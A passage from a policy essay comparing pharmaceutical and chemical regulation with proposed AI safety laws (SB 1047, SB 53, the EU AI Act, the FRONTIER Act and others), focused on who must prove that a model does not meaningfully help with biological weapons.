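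A rise in heroin use after August 2010 could have had other causes. A 2015 study summarised by HCPLive found that overdoses from prescription opioids fell by 20% over two years while heroin overdoses rose by 23%, but another widely used opioid had left the market at about the same time. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2017) compared states to separate these causes. If the new tablet was driving people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where people had misused OxyContin most. They concluded that the change explained "a substantial share" of the increase. Purdue responded that government officials had been urging companies to develop such painkillers (Medical Xpress, 2017).

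Economists at Notre Dame and Boston University used a different method and reached a similar conclusion, partly from the timing. Prescription opioid use stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began climbing the next month, according to the University of Notre Dame. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the economists report no evidence that heroin and opioid deaths combined fell. Neither team could run an experiment, and states with a lot of OxyContin misuse may have differed in other relevant ways.

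The FDA's advisers met to discuss Purdue's required studies in September 2020, ten years after the new OxyContin tablet went on sale. Most concluded that it had meaningfully reduced snorting and injecting, but not overall opioid abuse or overdoses, according to The Hospitalist (2020). Citeline's *OxyContin Abuse-Deterrent Postmarketing Data Are In. Now What?* reported that some advisers asked the agency what a "meaningful reduction" was. There is even less evidence for other abuse-deterrent opioids because, an FDA official told The Hospitalist, too few people took them.

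Purdue could show in a laboratory that its tablet was hard to crush. Showing that people snorted and injected it less took years of real-world data, and nobody has shown that the change saved lives overall. Similarly, an AI developer can test whether its filters stop dangerous answers, and it may be able to estimate from its records how often real users get past them. But it cannot learn by testing its own product whether the filters make a biological attack less likely, because that depends on what else an attacker can use.

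The evidence on that last point will also be much weaker for AI. The OxyContin researchers had thousands of deaths a year to count, whereas there may be no attacks to count even if the safeguards on AI models fail.

Substitution might be weaker for AI, though. Heroin was already on sale in most American cities and had much the same effect as a crushed tablet. If one chatbot refuses to help with virology, there may be no other that is as capable and will help.

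### The same chemicals under opposite defaults

Medicines are unusual in that nearly every rich country puts the burden of proof on the maker. By contrast, the United States and Europe made opposite choices about who bears that burden for many of the same industrial chemicals.

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as REACH, has an article headed "No data, no market". A company generally cannot make or import a tonne or more of a substance in a year without registering it and supplying information about its hazards. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, by contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to demonstrate certain risks before it could make companies do further tests, as GAO told Congress in 2009. Companies also did not have to test new chemicals before submitting them for review, and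 GAO found in 2005 that they generally had not. Once REACH's deadlines had passed, a missing toxicity study could keep a solvent off the market in Germany while it stayed on sale in Ohio.

Since Congress reversed the default for new chemicals in 2016, the EPA has had to decide whether each one is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk" under its expected uses. Squire Patton Boggs (2016), a law firm, notes that these include "reasonably foreseen" uses as well as intended ones. The EPA has read the law as generally excluding deliberate misuse, such as sniffing a solvent to get high. A similar rule for AI would therefore have to mention misuse explicitly, or it might not cover biological weapons.

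The new American law still sets no minimum amount of safety data, according to *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*, a summary by the campaign group Toxic-Free Future. Manufacturing Dive reported that reviews have also run late, and that manufacturers complained to GAO that this put new chemicals at a disadvantage. Delay also harms safety if customers keep using an older, more toxic product. Similarly, a slow review of an AI model could leave people using an older one with weaker safeguards.

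European officials reviewing the REACH law found "important data gaps" in companies' registrations, according to slides from ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency. For a time, the agency's software checked little more than whether the required boxes contained text, so companies could meet a burden of proof that sounded strict by typing something in each box.

### Could an AI developer prove its case like a drug company?

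Hinton's billion dollars is close to the average cost of a new drug, but that average covers more than convincing the FDA. Medical Xpress' *Mean cost of bringing new drug to US market is $879.3 million* (2024) summarises a study whose average includes failed drugs and the cost of tying up money for years. The direct cost of developing one successful drug was about $173 million. Human trials last nearly eight years on average and account for 69% of research and development costs, according to ASPE, a research office in the US health department.

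Alan al-Qarih, an AI analyst, objects in Sky News Arabia's *FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟* that a drug takes ten years to reach patients while an AI model is out of date in six months. His objection is a good reason not to copy the drug timetable, but a weaker reason not to require proof. Drug trials are slow largely because researchers must find enough patients and wait to see what happens to them, whereas many tests of an AI model take days. A two-month review would still use up a third of the model's six months.

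Drug companies can prove their case partly because a drug has a defined use. A company seeking FDA approval for a pill to treat high blood pressure in adults can test it in adults with high blood pressure. A general-purpose model has no single defined use, so no trial could show that it is safe for everything people do with it. But a company assessing a drug's potential for abuse does not have to study every use either. Similarly, an AI regulator could ask developers to test only how much a model helps people with specified laboratory tasks.

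A drug trial also needs an outcome that researchers can measure. If they cannot wait for the one they care about, the FDA sometimes accepts a substitute, such as whether a drug shrinks tumours. Since 1992 it has had a formal process for approving some drugs this way, on condition that the company later confirms a benefit to patients. Success at harmless laboratory tasks is a similar substitute for the risk of an attack, except that nobody can do the confirming study. OxyContin shows the risk of relying on substitutes, because after its reformulation, snorting and injecting fell without any clear fall in overdoses.

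The comparison is weakest on the third condition, a stable product. A tablet sold in 2020 contains the same drug as the one in the trial, while a developer may change a chatbot several times a year and connect it to new software. Repeating every study after every change would be impractical. The rules for generic drugs offer a partial solution. Since 1984, a generic's maker has not had to repeat the original trials if it shows that its product delivers the same amount of the active ingredient to the bloodstream over the same time. A developer could similarly show that an update is no better at dangerous biology than the version a regulator has already approved, and that its safeguards are no easier to defeat.

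That would work for minor updates if the tests were good enough, though no single measurement of a model is as informative as the level of a drug in the blood. But a new model whose selling point is greater knowledge of biology would need a full review, as a new drug does.

Drug companies also know in advance what evidence the FDA wants. When the Trump administration restricted new AI models in June 2026, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission. It predicted that the administration would refuse every request until a standard existed. The Cato Institute (2026) worries that officials with the power to approve models would use that power to punish companies they disliked. A published standard would not prevent that, but a rejected company could cite it in court.

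## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

No American state has given its officials the power to keep an AI model off the market because the developer's evidence is weak, as the FDA can with drugs. California considered a weaker version of that power in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, the bill Andrew Ng was opposing when he compared AI to electric motors. It would have required developers to guard against several harms, including the creation or use of a biological weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties." The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

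The bill applied only to very large models. By June it covered those whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. The computing threshold was roughly ten times the amount used to train any model then in existence, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### Three standards of proof

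Between March and August, what a developer had to show about biological weapons became steadily easier to prove:

| Draft | Operative words | What the developer would have had to show |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | "reasonably exclude the possibility" | The model would not make such a weapon significantly easier to create or use |
| June 2024 | "reasonable assurance" | Its safety plan would prevent the model from posing an unreasonable risk of enabling such a weapon |
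| August 2024 | "reasonable care" | It had done what a reasonable developer would do to avoid that risk |

The March draft called the first of these a "positive safety determination". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains that a developer had to make it before training the model, sign it under penalty of perjury, and leave a margin for safety. The developer also had to account for anything the model could do after outside experts had modified it. This was an inability argument, but the developer did not have to claim that the model could give no help at all, because the draft used a test of marginal risk. It counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model.

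A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol, and test it after training. The developer could then release the model with safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use it to cause one of the listed harms. The March draft therefore accepted either an inability argument or a safeguards argument.

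The marked-up text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) shows that in April legislators renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. A developer could also claim the exemption if its model was no more capable than one that already had it. *Thoughts on SB 1047* points out that, in principle, only the makers of the most powerful models would have had to justify an exemption without relying on an earlier one.

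The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer had to test a model to qualify for the exemption, but could not train the model until it qualified. It called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop companies from training advanced models. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but a developer without the exemption could still have trained its model under the safety protocol. The Assembly committee also found the timing confusing, and removed the exemption in June. The amended bill would have required every developer of a covered model to have a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk.

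The August amendments replaced "assurance" with "care". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave in unexpected ways and that developers cannot foresee every harm. A court would consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

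If every leading developer had used the same weak test of virology skills because no better one existed, a company that ran it might well have taken reasonable care. But it could not have offered reasonable assurance that its model was safe.

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed prohibited releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable one of the listed harms. This part of the bill still concerned the model itself, so even a careful developer could conceivably have had to keep its model off the market.

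However, none of these drafts required an official to approve a release. In the final version, the developer would assess its own model, release it, and send the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days. If the attorney general disagreed, the state would have to take the company to court and prove a violation. This was much closer to the ephedra rules than to affirmative safety, because the developer had to produce the evidence but the state would lose if that evidence was inconclusive.

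### The argument over "prove"

Many opponents described SB 1047 as much stricter than it was. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* claimed that the exemption would make developers "guarantee that their models cannot be misused". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes a similar letter from researchers at Caltech, who thought it "virtually impossible" to be certain that no use of a model would be catastrophic. They were right, but the bill did not require certainty, because when they wrote, it defined reasonable assurance as something that "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty."

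Brookings thinks this misunderstanding was probably one reason legislators removed "reasonable assurance" from the bill. It also criticises the startup investor Y Combinator for promoting the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Perjury in California requires a person to state something they know is false, so an honest mistake would not have counted, but legislators removed the perjury penalty anyway.

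The AI Alliance had a better argument. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, it said the exemption would be "nearly impossible to meet" because the test counted capabilities that appeared only after third-party experts had modified the model. For example, a model that can answer few questions about viruses today might answer many after a specialist trains it on virology papers.

The Assembly committee also worried about who was responsible for modified copies of a model. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible until someone else had used 3 × 10^25 operations on extra training, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model subject to the bill. Much less training can change how a model behaves. OpenAI said that its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 further examples, which the committee put at around 200,000 tokens, or pieces of text.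 That is about one part in 65 million of the 13 trillion tokens that GPT-4 learned from, according to leaked figures that the committee thought roughly right. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of modifications, and its solution was to let a state agency revise the threshold from 2027.

The problem is less serious for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the company can refuse to train it on dangerous material.

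Other critics doubted that the tests were good enough. House Science Committee Democrats wrote to the speaker of the California Assembly that standards and evaluations for AI were "significantly underdeveloped". Instead, they wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to make weapons. Such rules were not a ready alternative, since the Senate's DNA screening bill was still more than a year away.

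### Information that anyone can find

Under SB 1047, a developer would not have been responsible for harm caused by information that people could easily get elsewhere. The exact wording of this exemption matters for biology, where a model's advice may combine facts from many published papers.

Early drafts dealt with this through a test of whether the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The Assembly committee thought this test was too broad. For example, if a robot stabbed people, its developer could argue that a person could just as easily have used a knife. In June, the committee replaced the test with an exclusion for "publicly accessible" information. It admitted that this was imperfect, partly because information online might have come from another advanced AI.

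The final bill excluded information only if it was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person from sources other than a covered model". Calvin gives the example of a model combining obscure virology papers into a plan for a biological weapon. Each paper might be public, but combining them would take an expert, so the exclusion would not protect the developer.

That reading is sensible, but the bill's wording leaves room for dispute. The bill referred only to access, and an ordinary person can download a virology paper without understanding it. A court would have had to decide whether a model that explains a public paper to a novice is providing public information or something new. An uplift trial could have helped by showing how far novices get with the papers alone.

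The phrase "other than a covered model" also ruled out the circular defence that a competitor's equally capable model would have given the same answers. A developer could still point to smaller models that the bill did not cover.

### When the state could go to court

The August amendments also restricted the main civil penalty to violations that had caused death, injury or property damage, or created "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". Anthropic had asked for the change. According to Brookings, it meant the attorney general could sue only once a critical harm had happened or was about to happen.

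This overstates the effect of the amendment. The final text has no such limit on injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. Calvin notes that California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he calls "high but reachable". The attorney general could therefore have asked a court to block a dangerous release before anyone was hurt. Earlier drafts allowed court orders only after harm or an imminent threat but put no such condition on the civil penalty, according to both committees' summaries.

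An injunction is more useful than a fine for preventing a biological attack. But to get one in time, the attorney general would have needed early evidence of the danger, and the bill's main source of such evidence was the developer's own testing. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Researchers and companies were both divided over the bill. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents, along with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio disagreed with Li, and Bengio called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation". Anthropic gave the bill measured support after the amendments, saying that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years. Some advocates of stricter rules thought the amendments had weakened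 the bill too much.

Governor Newsom's main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), was that the bill used cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted regulation to be based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

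Newsom's point about small models is sound for biology, where a model trained on genetic sequences may need far less computing power than a leading chatbot. But it is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left them all uncovered. His point about high-risk settings suits an AI that approves loans or runs a power station, but not biological misuse, because a person could ask an ordinary chatbot at home for help with a weapon.

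Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted." He did not argue that developers would be unable to meet the bill's standard of proof.

### SB 53 and the duty to follow a plan

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose final report appeared in June 2025. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, used its recommendations in a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

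SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. They must also publish a report when they release a new model. But the law does not prohibit the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (July 2025), the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the plans. The July draft would have allowed a developer to release a model that posed a catastrophic risk if the developer published its reasons.

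Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the state has to prove the breach. This should be fairly easy if a company publishes nothing or breaks a specific promise. Suppose a developer promises extra filters for any model that raises novices' success at a laboratory task by more than 10 percentage points, then measures a rise of 15 points and releases the model without the filters. The state could prove its case from the developer's own documents. If its plan had set the limit at 20 points, the same release would have been legal. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that a 20-point limit was unreasonable.

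A developer therefore has a reason to keep its promises vague. SB 53 partly counteracts this by requiring the plan to cover certain topics and prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But according to a September 2025 analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments exempted false statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time. Companies would send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to state officials in confidence instead of publishing them.

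The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The smallest companies with the full set of duties have annual revenue of about $500 million, so the new maximum is less than one day's revenue for them. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million.

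The Assembly committee had also proposed annual outside audits from 2030. Legislators dropped them before the final vote.

### New York, Illinois and a second California bill

New York also retreated from a stricter bill. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended version largely follows SB 53. From January 2027, large developers must publish and follow a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. They do not have to meet a separate safety standard or hire an auditor. The attorney general must prove any breach and can seek penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones.

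Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An audit gives the state better evidence than a company's description of its own conduct, but how much it protects the public depends on what the auditor checks. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its plan will miss flaws in the plan itself, so the company with the 20-point limit in the invented example would pass. Even if an audit found failures, the burden of proof would not be reversed, since the state would still have to prove a violation.

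California's SB 813 (2026) takes a different approach to outside checks. Under its early drafts in 2025, a developer could have released its model without a certificate, or had a state-approved private body certify that the model met the body's safety standard. An injured person who sues normally has to prove that the developer was careless, and a certificate would have made this harder.

### Was the retreat necessary?

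One view is that legislators dropped a requirement nobody could meet. If researchers cannot yet measure how much a model adds to the risk of an attack, a law that depends on the answer will produce either guesswork or a ban. A standard as vague as "unreasonable risk" also invites political abuse. Every company can already publish a plan, however. Published plans and test results also let outsiders compare developers, and legislators could later require the best practices.

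The other view is that states removed the most important test, which is whether a model is safe enough to release. Under SB 53, a company can publish a poor plan, follow it carefully, and release a dangerous model without breaking the law. A drug company that follows its testing plan perfectly must still show the FDA that the results are good enough.

The first view is right about the March 2024 draft, at least for models that other people could modify. It is much less convincing about the bill Newsom vetoed. Legislators had by then replaced the requirement to prove a negative, which critics called impossible, with a duty to take reasonable care. A competent company could meet that duty, and courts have long judged reasonable care without an exact measure of risk.

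But SB 1047 would probably have stopped few releases. It set no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk, and the attorney general would have had to persuade a court using the same incomplete evidence that divides experts. Ephedra stayed on sale for years under a comparable burden of proof, despite reports of deaths. The state would have had the best chance against a company that had skipped obvious tests or ignored alarming results.

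Developers also still have a duty of reasonable care under ordinary injury law, as Brookings points out, so victims of an attack could sue a careless developer. California gave up a way for the state to enforce that duty before an attack happens. SB 53 gives the attorney general no way to make a developer improve its biology tests, even if its published plan shows that they are far too easy.

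## The EU's AI Act and the US federal bills of 2026

European officials can tell a developer that its biology tests are too easy, which California's attorney general cannot do. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in Europe. It presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold.

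Since August 2025 these companies, which the Act calls providers, have had to test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They have until August 2027 to comply for models they were already selling when these duties began.

### Accepting a risk in writing

The Act describes these duties only broadly, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to explain how a provider can meet them. The European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and satisfy the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

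Under the Code's safety chapter, a provider must always examine the risk that its model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, including by making such weapons significantly easier for malicious people to develop or use. The provider must also decide what level of risk it will accept, usually by defining tiers of measurable capability. A tier might begin where a model raises novices' success at a laboratory task by more than 10 percentage points.

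The provider must then leave a safety margin for anything its tests may have missed and go ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. It explains that judgment in a report, which it must generally send to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on sale.

The provider therefore has the burden of proof, but it writes the first draft of the standard and does not have to wait for the Commission's reply. The EU rules are still stricter than California's SB 53 because the Commission can object to the limit itself, while SB 53 lets a developer choose a lax limit and then keep to it.

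The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Officials can demand documents, test a model themselves or appoint experts to do it, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn. Officials may hold talks with the provider before taking such measures, so enforcement can begin without outsiders noticing.

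Part of the burden moves back to the Commission at this stage. The Commission can make a provider add protections against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation of the model raises a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission would find it easier to fine a provider that refused to hand over its documents than one that submitted a complete but weak argument.

### The FRONTIER Act

No US federal law requires a developer to evaluate such risks before release. The most detailed proposal to change this is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that members of both parties proposed several AI bills, including this one, between July and September, some in response to the attack on Hugging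 Face.

The FRONTIER Act would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report by the time of release, including the results of any assessments of catastrophic risk. Large developers would also have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an auditor every year. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the plans, which could include better biology tests.

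The strictest duties would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). These companies would have to hire a government-licensed verifier to assess them continually. The bill calls this "ongoing assessment", while Reuters' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats* describes it as a requirement to "embed" independent evaluators. Verifiers could see records and systems and question staff on request, and would report at least every six months.

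A verifier would judge whether the developer's protections were adequate as well as whether the developer had followed its own plan, but it could not veto a release. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or intended to do about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on the reply. Officials could write rules that make some corrections mandatory.

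Developers would choose their own verifiers, so verifiers might be reluctant to criticise them. To counter this, the bill would revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

There is no agreement yet on the tests that verifiers would use. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticised OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules because its main requirements rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would propose their methods when they applied for a licence. That avoids writing immature tests into law, but a developer could look for the verifier with the easiest tests.

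### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Verifiers would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. This is close to the FDA's approach to medicines and different from the fixed risk limits that Wasil and colleagues propose.

A developer could meet the definition without taking worthwhile precautions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model saves 2,000 lives a year through faster medical research and leads to 500 deaths a year on average through misuse, and that an inexpensive filter would prevent 400 of those deaths. The benefits would outweigh the risk even without the filter, so the developer could leave it out and still meet the definition. A better test would also require the developer to have taken every precaution that was worth its cost.

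The bill handles public information more carefully than SB 1047 did. It excludes information that people can get "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model", and it counts general-purpose AI models of any size as foundation models. A developer therefore could not defend its model by showing that a smaller chatbot gives the same answers. It would also be harder to argue that a clear plan was already public because its parts were scattered across 50 virology papers.

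### Suspending a model in an emergency

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be "present or impending", foreseeable and material, and must involve a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

The definition's literal wording does not require an attack to be close. A model on sale today that might help with an attack in five years arguably already presents a foreseeable risk. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly, but the secretary would decide first.

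A provisional order could last up to 45 days and would need only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, and could ask for a hearing afterwards. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order.

The government would therefore have the burden of proof, but it would be a light one. The secretary could choose the hearing officer, and apart from constitutional challenges, no court could review a provisional order before the secretary issued a final one. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Judges could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because they would have weighed the evidence differently.

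In return, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether this limit would have prevented the June export order that led Anthropic to switch off two models, because the order included no reason.

### The Senate's duty of care

John Thune, the Republican majority leader, negotiated the Senate's main proposal with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had published no text by 14 September, so the proposal is known only from press reports. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that developers would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.

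*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, and that government auditors could also test its products. Reuters could not determine which steps would count as reasonable.

This would put a burden on the developer only when the secretary asked, which could be before release, long afterwards, or never. The power to send in auditors would make the government less dependent on the company's own evidence. That dependence was a weakness of SB 1047.

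The negotiators were also considering a power to block unsafe models, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. It matters who would have to go to court first. If the government could block a model and leave the company to sue, the model would stay off the market during the case, whereas if the government had to sue, the model would stay on sale unless a judge intervened.

### Persuading a judge first

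Anthropic chose the second arrangement in a draft bill it gave to members of Congress. The draft is private, but *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes its main terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

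Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* explains. The test concerns the risk of such harm, so a judge could stop a model before anyone was hurt, though the headline could suggest otherwise.

Developers would still have to test their models, publish the results and let independent evaluators review them. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The government would therefore get much of its evidence from the developer and the evaluator, but would lose if that evidence was inconclusive.

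An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the draft represents proposals the company had been making since June (*Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*). However, Anthropic's June framework (2026) was more open about enforcement. One option would let an agency prohibit further releases if a developer had not completed its evaluations, or if the evaluator had lacked the time or access to test the model properly. The agency would have to prove only that the model had not been properly examined, rather than that it was dangerous.

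Requiring a judge's agreement protects companies from officials who might punish them for political reasons, but it also takes time. For imminent risks, the framework suggests fast-tracked lawsuits or temporary restrictions that would expire unless a court upheld them.

### Testing before use, and suing afterwards

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants stricter AI rules, published a competing bill, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December. According to its summary, the bill would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

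A developer can meet a duty to test by letting independent experts run their tests, whatever they find. A duty to pass those tests also requires a pass mark and a rule for unclear results. In earlier recommendations to the Senate, the Future of Life Institute wanted developers to bear the burden of proving that a system is suitable for release, and auditors to have the power to prohibit a system.

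In a model bill on liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026) also uses the objection about impossible proof against developers, arguing that requiring victims to prove negligence is "an impossible burden" when only a few companies have access to the evidence. The bill would hold developers strictly liable, as the law does for people who use explosives. Victims of a biological attack would not need that evidence, because they would not have to prove negligence, but they would normally still have to show that the model contributed to the attack.

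A House Democrat has drafted a bill with a similar aim. It would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. On the same day, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Other proposals deal with what happens once a system is running. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep a way to shut their systems down. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, describes a range of responses, from limiting a model's capabilities to shutting it down completely.

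### The White House accord

The only one of these federal measures in effect is an accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed with President Trump in September. It mostly covers voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

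A company that ignored the accord would not have to prove anything to the government, but the accord could still matter in a lawsuit over whether the company took reasonable care. If most leading developers hired outside auditors, a company that did not might have trouble explaining why.

### One model with inconclusive tests

These designs differ most clearly when the evidence is poor. In the invented trial described earlier, 10 of 100 novices succeeded with the internet alone and 15 of 100 succeeded with the internet and a model, so the true uplift could be anywhere from about −4 to +14 percentage points.

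Suppose a very large developer ran this trial on a new model, M. The developer's safety plan requires strong biology filters for any model with an uplift above 10 points. The developer wants to sell M through its own website without those filters.

With no other evidence about M, the trial implies roughly an 86% chance that M helps novices at least slightly, and a 14% chance that it helps them by more than 10 points. A government that had to show that M is probably over the 10-point limit would therefore fail, and so would a developer that had to show with 95% confidence that M is under it.

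Under the EU's Code, the provider should not release M without the filters, because the Code requires a safety margin and a one-in-seven chance of exceeding the provider's own limit leaves little. The provider could add the filters, test them and argue that they make the risk acceptable. But it does not need permission, so it could also release M unfiltered and defend that decision to the Commission later.

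Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could release M once it had published its results. The verifier might recommend filters, and the commerce secretary might suspend M. A 14% chance of a large uplift could conceivably count as "adequate evidence", especially alongside other signs of danger, but the bill does not require the secretary to act.

Under the Senate draft, M would probably ship unless the government blocked it. The developer could cite the trial as proof of reasonable care. The secretary could reply that a careful company with such an unclear result would have installed the filters or run a larger trial. The outcome would depend on a definition of "reasonable" that the negotiators had not made public.

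Under Anthropic's draft, M would ship. The trial measures success at a harmless task and cannot establish even a small uplift with the usual statistical confidence. A judge is unlikely to conclude from it that M poses a near-term risk of 50 casualties. The government would need other evidence, such as intelligence that a particular group was using M to plan an attack.

| Design | Who must persuade whom | Can M ship without the filters? |
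|---|---|---|
| EU rules | The provider must persuade the Commission, usually after release | It should not, but no official has to approve the release |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary must justify a suspension, first within the department | Yes, unless the secretary suspends it |
| Senate draft | The developer must persuade the commerce secretary, if asked | Probably, unless the government blocks it |
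| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge | Yes |

If the developer added filters that worked well, it could probably release M under all four. The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about who can require the filters while M's abilities are uncertain. A larger trial might also settle the matter. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 2 to 8 points, so the developer could show that M was under its limit.

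### After the November elections

None of the federal bills had become law by early December. The Senate talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and the FRONTIER Act was still before a House committee that month (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January expire, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

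Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The original would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. Her new version would override only less strict state laws.

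Cruz has also said he hopes the two parties can agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Experience in the states suggests that a modest bill is more likely to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals failed, while those that matched what companies already did became law.

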